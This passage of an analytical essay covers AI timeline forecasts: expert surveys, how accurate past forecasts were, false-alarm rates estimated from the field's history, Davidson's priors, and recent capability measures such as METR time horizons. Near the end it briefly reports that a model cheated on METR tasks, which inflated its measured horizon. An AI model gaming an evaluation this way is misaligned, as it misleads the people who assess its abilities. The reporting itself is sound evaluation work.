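Surveys became more common after 2005. In the early 2010s, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* surveyed four groups, whose median dates fell between 2040 and 2050. Grace then began a much larger series of surveys, writing to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences. She put two versions of the main question to randomly chosen groups. One asked when unaided machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the other asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. The dates below are the years by which respondents, taken together, gave even odds of machines doing this.

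| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two columns are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that were better at every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Instead, it is between 69 and 104 years later. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suggests that many respondents had no settled view and formed one as they answered. They might design vision programs or robot arms without having thought about when machines would match people. The question about occupations also followed questions about particular jobs, which may have drawn respondents' attention to the difficulties.

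Forecasts also differed depending on whether respondents gave a year or a probability. In 2016, respondents who gave the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of passing one image-recognition test chose 2020. Those who gave the probability that it would pass by 2026 said 50%.

Grace defends other parts of the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only 15% of the people she contacted in 2023 took part, but response rates in large surveys of specialists are often no higher. The invitations also concealed the subject, so people who worry about advanced AI had no special reason to accept.

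The changes between surveys are more informative than any single date, because the wording stayed almost the same. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved by one year. Over the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT, that date came forward by 13 years, and the date for automating every occupation came forward by 48. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also reports that respondents in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

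The newest median comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, reports that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050 in the spring of 2026. The panel defined AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. In most respects this is less demanding than Grace's definition, which includes physical work and allows no exceptions, yet the panel's median date is three years later than Grace's. The two surveys asked different people, so the later date does not prove that experts have become more cautious. The panel members took some care over their answers, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

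LEAP has also had trouble with wording. It asked what share of its panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress had come closest to the truth. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report in November 2025 after readers objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

In both 2023 and 2026, the median expert put human-level AI 24 years ahead. This is just beyond the twenty-year limit for counting a prediction as an alarm, and much later than many company leaders predict. People raising the alarm are a minority now, as they were in 1972.

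### How accurate recent forecasts have been

Nobody can yet check those dates, but the same surveys included shorter-term milestones. Alexander graded 32 of them in 2023, and the experts surveyed in 2016 had done well. They had expected six milestones too early and six too late, and only one miss fell outside the range they had considered 90% likely. That milestone was playing the video game *Angry Birds* as well as the best people, which machines still could not do.

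The experts of 2022 did much worse. Nine of the milestones had already been reached or were reached within about a year, all sooner than the median forecast, and eight came earlier than respondents had thought at all likely. Alexander's judges found that ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, met five milestones that the experts had placed four to ten years away. The median respondent expected a machine to beat top poker players in 2027, although one had already done so in 2019.

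This result is partly due to when the forecasts were graded. The earliest median forecast in the 2022 survey was for 2024, so in 2023 a milestone could have arrived early but could not yet be late. How early the milestones arrived is better evidence than the count of nine early and none late. Alexander also found that the typical expected date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, so respondents were partly predicting a fixed number of years ahead, regardless of when they were asked.

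Questions about a value on a fixed date avoid this problem, because forecasts can be too high or too low. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting website Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not biased in either direction. Forecasters had underestimated scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the measures they overestimated had little to do with AI progress. The computing questions, for example, were mostly about supercomputers for scientific simulation.

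The tournament also showed that the subject is hard to forecast. About 70% of the forecasts beat a guess that gave every possible answer equal probability, but the average score was well below the site's average on similar questions.

The forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 failed much more clearly. The actual score in competition mathematics was nearly four times the forecast. Forecasters also expected the best model to reach 57% by June 2022 on a test of knowledge in dozens of academic and professional subjects, and it reached 68%. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that Steinhardt had expected even slower progress in mathematics than the forecasters did. His own forecasts for the following year were much better, and both results fell near the middle of the range he had given. The blog also found that language and programming had improved faster than experts expected in the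 2016 survey, while games and robotics had improved more slowly.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030. If enthusiasm makes people overestimate progress, this group's forecasts should show it.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
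|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering (expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

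The forecasters overestimated progress on only one of the five tests, and predicted about half the actual revenue. Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. But many of them assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure, still too low. They overestimated public concern. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later.

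The biggest miss is in mathematics. In 2016 the median expert thought AI would prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, but in 2022 the median answer was 2037. In 2025 LEAP asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave AI a 30% or lower chance of solving one by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). One of the problems is the Riemann hypothesis, and in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of it found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

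### Too early or too late

Since about 2021, forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts over eighteen months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he had some interest in this conclusion, but he found that his own forecasts were also too slow. Even the AI Futures Project, known for its early dates, called the latest acceleration "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

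The pattern is strongest for tests of language, programming and mathematics. Forecasts about robots and public attitudes have more often been too early, as were the promises about driverless cars and radiologists. Epoch AI warns that tests have clearer goals and quicker feedback than real work. A forecaster could therefore underestimate progress on every test and still expect machines to do people's jobs too soon.

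Human-level machines have not arrived, so the only predictions about them that anyone can score are the ones that have already failed. The long list of premature dates therefore cannot show that researchers are optimistic by nature, and their recent record on questions that could have turned out either way suggests that most of them are not.

That record is less reassuring about the people raising the alarm, who include company leaders, the one group Todd found too optimistic. Their error was small, though, as he estimates that what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. If longer forecasts were off by the same proportion, a machine promised in three years would arrive in three to nine. Nobody has tested whether they are, and what Simon predicted within twenty years has still not happened after more than sixty.

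## From the historical record to a false-alarm rate

The share of past alarms that proved false must be 100% until human-level machines arrive, so it doesn't help us judge the next alarm. The false-alarm rate is more useful, and it can be low even when most alarms are false, as in a famous case from weather forecasting.

### Two ways to count false alarms

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives his results:

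| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were usually wrong because tornadoes are rare, but they were still well worth hearing. Of the 100 tornadoes he forecast, 72 did not occur. There were 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so his false-alarm rate was 2.6%. He forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred, a detection rate of 55%. Dividing the detection rate by the false-alarm rate gives a likelihood ratio of about 21. The odds of a tornado were about 1 to 54 overall, and about 1 to 2.6 when he forecast one.

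Finley claimed that his tornado forecasts were more than 95% accurate. A critic replied that anyone could reach 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Similarly, an AI sceptic who has said "not this decade" in every decade since 1956 has yet to be proved wrong, but could have made those predictions without knowing anything about computers.

Meteorologists call the 72% the false alarm ratio and the 2.6% the false alarm rate. DTC's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts*, a guide for weather modellers, also calls the rate the probability of false detection, which is clearer. *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) reported that 10 of 26 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals had used the two terms inconsistently.

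Machine intelligence has not yet arrived in any period on record, but we can still estimate the false-alarm rate as the proportion of those periods in which researchers raised an alarm.

The record gives no such estimate of the detection rate, because there has not yet been a real arrival to detect or miss. Experts can miss an advance that is close. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day, and the first reactor ran nine years later. But the detection rate cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. If researchers would notice imminent machine intelligence only half the time, the ratio is half that maximum.

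### Alexander's objection

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander criticises arguments from failed predictions. He imagines a patient trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each time the patient takes the dose and is fine. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. If something is bound to happen at an unknown point, sensible people will warn of it before it does, and every warning except the last will look like a mistake. Alexander thinks the same is true of AI, since it would be surprising if AI never became powerful enough to be dangerous.

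He does not conclude that failed warnings count for nothing. The more confident a warning was, the more its failure should reduce trust. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two theories, one giving a 2% chance of disaster at each step and the other giving none. After three safe steps, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. If that theory had given a 90% chance at each step, its probability would have fallen to about 0.1%. Simon's unqualified twenty-year prediction of 1960 should therefore have reduced his credibility considerably. Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, so he should lose much less if that year passes without it.

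Alexander's objection defeats the argument that machine intelligence must be far off because people have wrongly said it was near. A false-alarm rate doesn't depend on that argument. It measures how often false alarms occurred over a fixed period, including the years that had none, so nobody can pick out only the embarrassing cases.

The doctor warned the patient at all three safe doses and at the fatal one, so his false-alarm rate and detection rate were both 100%, and his likelihood ratio was 1. His warnings therefore didn't help the patient tell which dose would kill. The patient should have stopped anyway, because larger doses are more dangerous whether or not a doctor says so. In Bayesian terms, that danger belongs in the prior. Similarly, a high false-alarm rate in AI would be a reason to give alarms little weight, but it wouldn't be evidence that human-level machines are a long way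 off.

### The count from 1956 to 2010

The period from the field's founding to 2010 divides into eleven windows of five years.

| Window | Main evidence | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1960 | Simon's twenty-year prediction | Yes |
| 1961–1965 | McCarthy's reported ten-year goal | Probably |
| 1966–1970 | Minsky's "within a generation" | Borderline |
| 1971–1975 | A quarter of specialists polled in 1972 expected success within twenty years | Borderline |
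| 1976–1980 | None | No |
| 1981–1985 and 1986–1990 | The expert-systems boom | Only on a looser definition |
| 1991–2010 (four windows) | Forecasts based mainly on computing power | No |

With so few windows, the simple fraction of four in eleven is an unreliable estimate. The method also fails for anything that has never happened, because it gives a probability of exactly zero. Statisticians deal with this by adding a few imaginary observations to the real ones. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains that Laplace's rule, the best known, adds one success and one failure. The Jeffreys version adds half of each, so the real observations outweigh the imaginary ones sooner. For *k* alarms in *n* windows, the Jeffreys estimate is (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1).

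Four alarm windows give a false-alarm rate of 4.5/12, or about 0.38. Including the expert-systems boom raises the count to six windows and the rate to 6.5/12, or about 0.54. The likelihood ratio of an alarm by itself is therefore at most 2.7 with four windows and 1.8 with six. Hearing that leading researchers think human-level machines may be twenty years away is, at best, about as informative as a single clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance. MacAskill's guess of 0.01 was far too low for evidence of this kind.

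These figures are rough. Even if the eleven windows were independent, the 95% range around the rate of 0.38 would run from about 0.14 to 0.65, and the ceiling on the ratio from about 7 down to 1.5. A strict reader might count only the first window as a false alarm, since Simon's statement clearly fits the definition, which would give a rate of 0.125 and a ceiling of 8.

Researchers in the quiet windows may have stayed silent for reasons that had little to do with the evidence. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, a training page for weather forecasters, notes that a forecaster can keep the share of false alarms down by rarely forecasting the event, at the risk of missing it more often. Something similar probably happened in AI. After the disappointments of the 1970s, talk of human-level machines could damage a researcher's reputation, and Legg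 remembered colleagues rolling their eyes at it as late as about 2010. An alarm raised then would have been stronger evidence than one raised today, when such talk attracts investors. The low rate in the quiet windows is therefore a poor guide to the present, and 0.38 may be too low for a field in which people speak freely.

### If no earlier evidence was as strong

The count so far does not distinguish between an alarm based on a checkers program and one based on a system that writes most of its maker's software. If none of the eleven windows contained evidence as strong as today's, then evidence of that strength appeared in zero of the eleven cases where machine intelligence was not imminent. The Jeffreys estimate of the false-alarm rate is then 0.5/12, or about 0.04, and the ceiling rises to 24.

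That looks like a large improvement, but it depends on having divided the period into windows of five years. The same 55 years give very different answers when divided in other ways:

| Division of the record | Number of cases | Estimated false-alarm rate | Highest likelihood ratio | The same with Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research approaches | 3 | 0.125 | 8 | 5 |
| Full decades | 5 | 0.083 | 12 | 7 |
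| Five-year windows | 11 | 0.042 | 24 | 13 |
| Single years | 55 | 0.009 | 112 | 57 |
| Months | 660 | 0.0008 | 1,322 | 662 |

Dividing the period into days would raise the Jeffreys ceiling to about 40,000. But counting the 1960s in days adds no new information about them, so something is wrong with the calculation.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain the mistake in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* with an imaginary region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. Two seismologists use Laplace's rule to find the chance of another ten years without one. The first treats the decade as one trial and gets 2/3. The second treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or about 52%. Their answers differ because they started from different assumptions without realising it. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a chance of 1 in 2 and the second gave it 1 in 11.

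Sevilla and Erdil's solution is a formula that gives the same answer however finely time is divided. If something has not happened in *T* years, the probability that it will not happen in the next *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). After 55 years without evidence like today's, the chance of seeing it in the next five years is about 8%, which gives a ceiling of 12. This ceiling is about half the Jeffreys figure because the formula adds one imaginary success instead of half of one.

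The formula does not set the length of the period, and the ceiling is 56 for a single year but 6.5 for a decade. The period should match the time over which the evidence has appeared. The present alarm had begun by 2023, and much of the evidence behind it is older, so using a single year makes the coincidence look more remarkable than it is. Five to ten years is more reasonable.

### Why single years are not separate cases

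The larger ceilings also rely on the false assumption that each year is independent of the others. Fifty-five quiet years would be strong evidence only if each had been a new opportunity for misleading signs to appear. Most of the researchers working in 1962 had also been working in 1961, and they were using the same programs on slightly better computers. Once it was clear that the 1961 programs were far less capable than today's, the following year added almost no information. Five-year windows reduce this problem but do not remove it, because the four alarm windows before 1976 belong to one episode, with Simon, Minsky and McCarthy at its centre throughout.

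Counting research approaches may be fairer, because strong evidence, misleading or not, tends to come from a new method that starts solving problems the old ones could not. Before deep learning there were arguably three approaches: general problem solving by search, early neural networks such as the perceptron, and expert systems. Each could have produced something as impressive as today's systems. If none did, the estimated rate is 0.5/4, or 0.125, and the ceiling is 8.

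The list of approaches is also open to dispute. The ceiling falls to 6 if the perceptron is left out as an early form of deep learning, and rises to 10 if the statistical methods of the 1990s are added. These differences are small compared with the gap between decades and single years. Counting approaches also hardly changes the result for alarms in general. Only the first of the three produced an alarm as defined here, which gives a rate of 1.5/4, or 0.38 again.

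The ceiling of 24 depends on the chance assumed at the start, because when the count is zero, the estimate comes largely from the imaginary observations. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that Laplace's rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives the event a 50% chance in the first period. The Jeffreys version also starts from 50%. Someone with good reason to think that evidence like today's would rarely appear by accident could start much lower. If they started from a 5% chance per five-year window and kept half an imaginary success, the ceiling would be 42. If they started from 1%, it would be 122.

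We cannot tell from history which starting figure is right, because eleven quiet windows would be unsurprising whether the true rate is 4% or 1%. A ratio well above 10 may therefore be justified, but the absence of earlier cases is too weak to support it. It would need an argument about the systems themselves, such as a reason why machines far from human level could not do what today's machines do.

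### Other reference classes

Opportunities for a false alarm can be measured in units other than calendar time. In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Alexander replies to the writer Freddie deBoer, who had argued that a 100-year lifetime is very unlikely to include the most important part of 300,000 years of human history. Counting years gives a chance of about 0.03%, which works for events spread evenly over time, such as asteroid strikes. For an event equally likely to happen to any person, the chance is about 7%, the share of all humans ever born who are alive now. For a great invention, Alexander prefers to measure technical and economic progress, and he estimates that about 15% of it has taken place during deBoer's life, which is several hundred times the figure from counting years.

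The unit matters for AI alarms too, because the field has grown so much. Davidson reports that the number of AI papers rose by about 11% a year over two decades. If research had grown at that rate from the field's beginning until 2026, more than four fifths of it would have been done since 2010. If misleading evidence appears in proportion to research, the quiet years before 2010 contain less than a fifth of the opportunities for it. Sevilla and Erdil's formula then gives an 81% chance that evidence as strong as today's would have appeared by now even if nothing were imminent. The ceiling falls to 1.2, so even very strong evidence would be almost worthless.

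Alexander instead measures progress in percentages, because a new tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 matters less than the development of farming that raised it from 10 to 100. Davidson likewise prefers to count each 1% increase in total research as one trial, because extra research brings diminishing returns. If total research grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials, so counting by calendar year is roughly right. Percentage growth seems the better unit, since a thousand papers today rarely change the field as much as a thousand did in 1965. But anyone who uses the higher ceilings is assuming that misleading evidence does not simply grow in proportion to the number of people producing it.

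A much wider reference class gives a much lower ratio. Ben Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists the technological disasters people have expected since the First World War, from the bombing of cities through nuclear fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear winter and global warming to AI. He observes that people give each disaster twenty or thirty years to arrive and then gradually lose interest. Every decade since 1918 has had at least one such fear, so the false-alarm rate for this class is close to 1, and widespread fear of a technology is almost no evidence of whether catastrophe is near.

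This is a fair point about public fear, but it doesn't apply well to the question of when capable machines will arrive. Most of the fears on the list were about the consequences of technologies that already existed, such as nuclear weapons, even if people misjudged those consequences. AI could arrive when predicted and still destroy nothing. Like the record of AI alarms, the list also contains no predictions that came true, since nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of the end of civilisation. Landau-Taylor himself recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits.

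### Where to begin and end the count

The count begins in 1956 because there was no field of AI to raise an alarm before then. This choice slightly raises the false-alarm rate, because the field's first window was also an alarm window. Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving out the first event when someone has chosen the starting date to include it. The starting date here is the founding of the field, but the first alarm came at almost the same time, since the founders were excited by their first working program. Leaving out the first window gives three alarms in ten windows and a rate of 0.32, so the ceiling rises only from 2.7 to 3.1.

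Where the count ends matters more. Counting the present excitement as another false alarm would assume that today's evidence is misleading, which is what the calculation is meant to test. It would change little for alarms in general, since five alarm windows out of fourteen give a rate of 0.37. For evidence as strong as today's, the count would go from zero in eleven to one in fourteen, with today's evidence as the one case, and the ceiling would drop from 24 to 10.

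The same objection applies to treating the years from 2011 to 2020 as quiet windows in which nothing was imminent. If human-level machines arrive in 2030, they were less than twenty years away for almost the whole of that decade, and an alarm in 2015 would have been correct. Strictly, a window can count as "not imminent" only twenty years after it closes, so even the window from 2006 to 2010 is not certain until 2030. Leaving that window out changes the rate for alarms from 0.38 to 0.41 and the ceiling for strong evidence from 24 to 22, so including it has little effect on the results.

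### The same decades in the prior

A likelihood ratio is no use without a prior to multiply. Davidson produced one for AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. The method has four steps:

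1. Treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI.
2. Choose a probability for the first trial. Davidson takes about 1 in 300, after considering how often ambitious scientific fields reach their goals, how often technology transforms society and how long famous mathematical conjectures stay open.
3. Lower the probability after each failure. With one imaginary success, the chance after *n* failed years is 1/(300 + *n*). By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1 in 364.
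4. Combine the yearly chances. Over the sixteen years to 2036 they add up to about 4%.

Laplace's rule would have given 20%, but only because it starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which would have been unreasonable in 1956. Davidson's result rises to 8% if the trials are increases in the total amount of research, and to 15% if they are increases in the computing power used to develop AI. He combined these versions, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. That 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

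Davidson admits that many of his inputs are highly subjective. A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of his method, called the method useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. Research indeed does not consist of separate attempts, but that matters less for the numbers. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 amounts to the claim that someone in 1956 should have expected AGI to take about 300 years, with great uncertainty either way, and people can debate that claim without believing in trials. Davidson also chooses his inputs so that the answer stays the same whether a trial is a month or a year, which avoids the seismologists' mistake.

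The long failure to build AGI lowers the yearly chance of success surprisingly little. Sixty-four years without success reduce it from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, a fall of less than a fifth. Even a starting chance of 1 in 100 would fall only to 1 in 164. People who think AGI is very unlikely in the next decade must therefore have some other reason, such as a belief that it was always going to take many centuries.

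Davidson's 8% prior would be higher if the past decades had not passed without human-level machines. Lowering it again because researchers have promised such machines since the 1950s without delivering any would count that failure twice. Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems could do and what researchers believed about them, so the pattern of alarms is new information, and a likelihood ratio based on it can properly be applied to his prior. The false-alarm rate uses the fact that no machine arrived only to decide which column each window belongs in.

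The early alarms must stay in the count, even if we leave the early decades out of the prior, as some people would. Davidson considers starting the prior in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, on the theory that earlier attempts had no chance. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, this raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from about 9% to 12%. But if the computers of 1960 were hopelessly slow, Simon's prediction was still a false alarm, and his confidence shows how easily a capable researcher can miss an obstacle of that size.

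Double counting can also make AGI look closer than it is. The version of the prior based on computing power gives 15% instead of 4% because Davidson expected computing power to grow quickly. Anyone who starts from 15% and then cites that growth as new evidence that AGI is near has counted it twice. Someone who starts from the calendar version can still cite the growth as evidence, because the person in isolation would know only how many years had passed.

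## Today's AI capabilities compared with earlier demonstrations

The historical record alone supports a likelihood ratio of about 10 for evidence as strong as today's, so a much higher ratio has to be justified by evidence about the systems themselves.

The demonstrations of 1956 to 1973 misled people for four main reasons. The problems were tiny, each program worked in a single domain, nobody measured progress over time, and methods that solved small problems failed on large ones. Today's systems do better in all four respects. But a difference raises the likelihood ratio only if it makes the evidence less likely in a world where transformative AI is not imminent. If such a world would produce the same evidence, the difference only makes the evidence more impressive.

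### Why a missing ability is more informative

A machine that can do nearly all intellectual work must be able to hold a conversation, so if no machine can, human-level machines are probably not close. Success at conversation is much weaker evidence that they are close, because a machine could converse well and still lack many other abilities it would need.

Suppose, for illustration, that machines could converse in 95% of the cases where transformative AI was imminent and in 50% of the cases where it was not. Finding that they can converse would multiply the odds that transformative AI is imminent by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Finding that they cannot would multiply those odds by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1.

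The machines of 1960 could not converse, recognise everyday objects or follow instructions for an unfamiliar job. Each failure was a good reason to doubt that machines would match people within twenty years. Current models can do all three, which removes some strong objections, but each success is only weak evidence that machines will soon match people.

An ability is strong evidence that transformative AI is imminent only if systems far from that point would rarely have it. Deep Blue and XCON show that a machine can be superhuman at one task, or save $40 million a year, decades before transformative AI arrives. A missing ability rules out imminent transformative AI only if developers cannot add it in time. The gaps in today's systems are therefore stronger evidence against a forecast for 2028 than against one for 2045.

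### From toy problems to paid work

SHRDLU could discuss a table, a box and a few blocks, whereas researchers now test AI agents on work that clients paid freelancers to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses such projects from fields including architecture, game development and video animation, and measures how often judges consider an agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

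In October 2025, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. Even Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on most projects, and a client who cannot predict which ones will fail has to check them all.

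The paid projects given to today's AI systems are real work, but so was configuring VAX computers, which XCON did reliably in the 1980s, when human-level machines were not near. Useful work is therefore weak evidence that such machines are near now, and the move from toy problems to paid projects mostly makes today's evidence more impressive rather than stronger. However, XCON could not also have drawn a floor plan, and the variety of today's projects is harder to dismiss than their commercial value.

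### One domain or many

Earlier systems owed their success to rules or hardware built for one task, such as R1's rules about computer parts or Deep Blue's chess chips. The models of 2026 write software, do freelance design work and prove theorems without engineers rebuilding them for each job.

Today's AI systems still have very uneven abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task they can complete. It has found similar exponential improvement in several domains, but from very different starting points. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects these lengths to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

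A sceptic could also say that this breadth is a large collection of narrow skills. The models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers trained them further on the kinds of task they wanted done. A better test of generality is whether a model can become good at something unfamiliar by practising it, as people do.

Epoch AI tested whether AI models improve with practice at *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game that people may play dozens of times before mastering. The models received the rulebook, a card database and a map. They played up to 30 times and were encouraged to take notes and learn from mistakes. Their goal was to score as well as possible in the last fifth of the games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed almost no improvement and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21.

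Newer models have overtaken those three, and one game is a small sample. But an inability to learn on the job could rule out imminent machine intelligence, because much professional skill comes from such learning. Developers may find a substitute, such as often retraining a model on records of its own work.

The breadth of today's models is the clearest example of evidence that would be less likely if machine intelligence were not imminent. Work on general problem solving, the perceptron and expert systems did not produce such breadth, and neither did Deep Blue or AlphaGo. How much breadth should count depends on how far the models' competence extends beyond what they were trained on.

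### A measured trend

In 1965 Dreyfus had to compare chess programs nine years apart to show that they had barely improved. METR's time horizons now give a much more regular measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and calculates it as follows:

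1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the result.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people took.
4. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

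A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time, on average, across tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people do, and their chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always solved a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

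The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks by November 2026, and estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

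The individual figures are uncertain, partly because long tasks are expensive to test on people. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its earlier set and relied on estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting errors in the human times might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

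Cheating causes larger problems. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR (2026) did not consider either figure robust.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four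 months, so an error of that size would shift the date when models reach a given level by only about that long. The analysis could not rule out that stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which would affect the trend.

It is less clear what the growth in AI time horizons means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less remarkable, but it does not explain the growth since March 2025, which started from about an hour, already past this easier range.

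Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, which represent the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. As a result, progress can look exponential on one scale and steady on another. This is a good reason not to read much into the shape of the curve, but it matters less for predicting when a model will complete a particular kind of task.

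The trend has worked fairly well for that purpose. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, mainly by extending past growth. Seven weeks later a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, more than twice the previous best, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours measured in November, on different tasks, is close to her original figure.

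A steady trend would not be unusual even if transformative AI were not imminent. Computing power grew exponentially for decades while human-level machines remained far off. The horizon trend is stronger evidence because it measures which tasks AI can complete instead of how fast hardware runs, and it has continued since 2019 without the kind of stall that discredited the chess predictions. Such a trend would be somewhat less likely if transformative AI were not imminent, but the tasks it covers are much tidier than most work.

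### Longer tasks and messier ones

The early programs could not solve longer problems because the number of possibilities they had to search grew exponentially with length. Length is now much less of an obstacle. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes an Epoch AI benchmark that tests whether agents can rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code. Performance now suffers more when the task is vague, depends on knowledge of a particular workplace or has no result that a computer can check.

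METR acknowledges that its tests have limits. The people who take them know as little about the background as a new employee would, so a task that takes them eight hours may take someone who already knows the project much less time. In METR's original study, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole work instead of running automatic checks.

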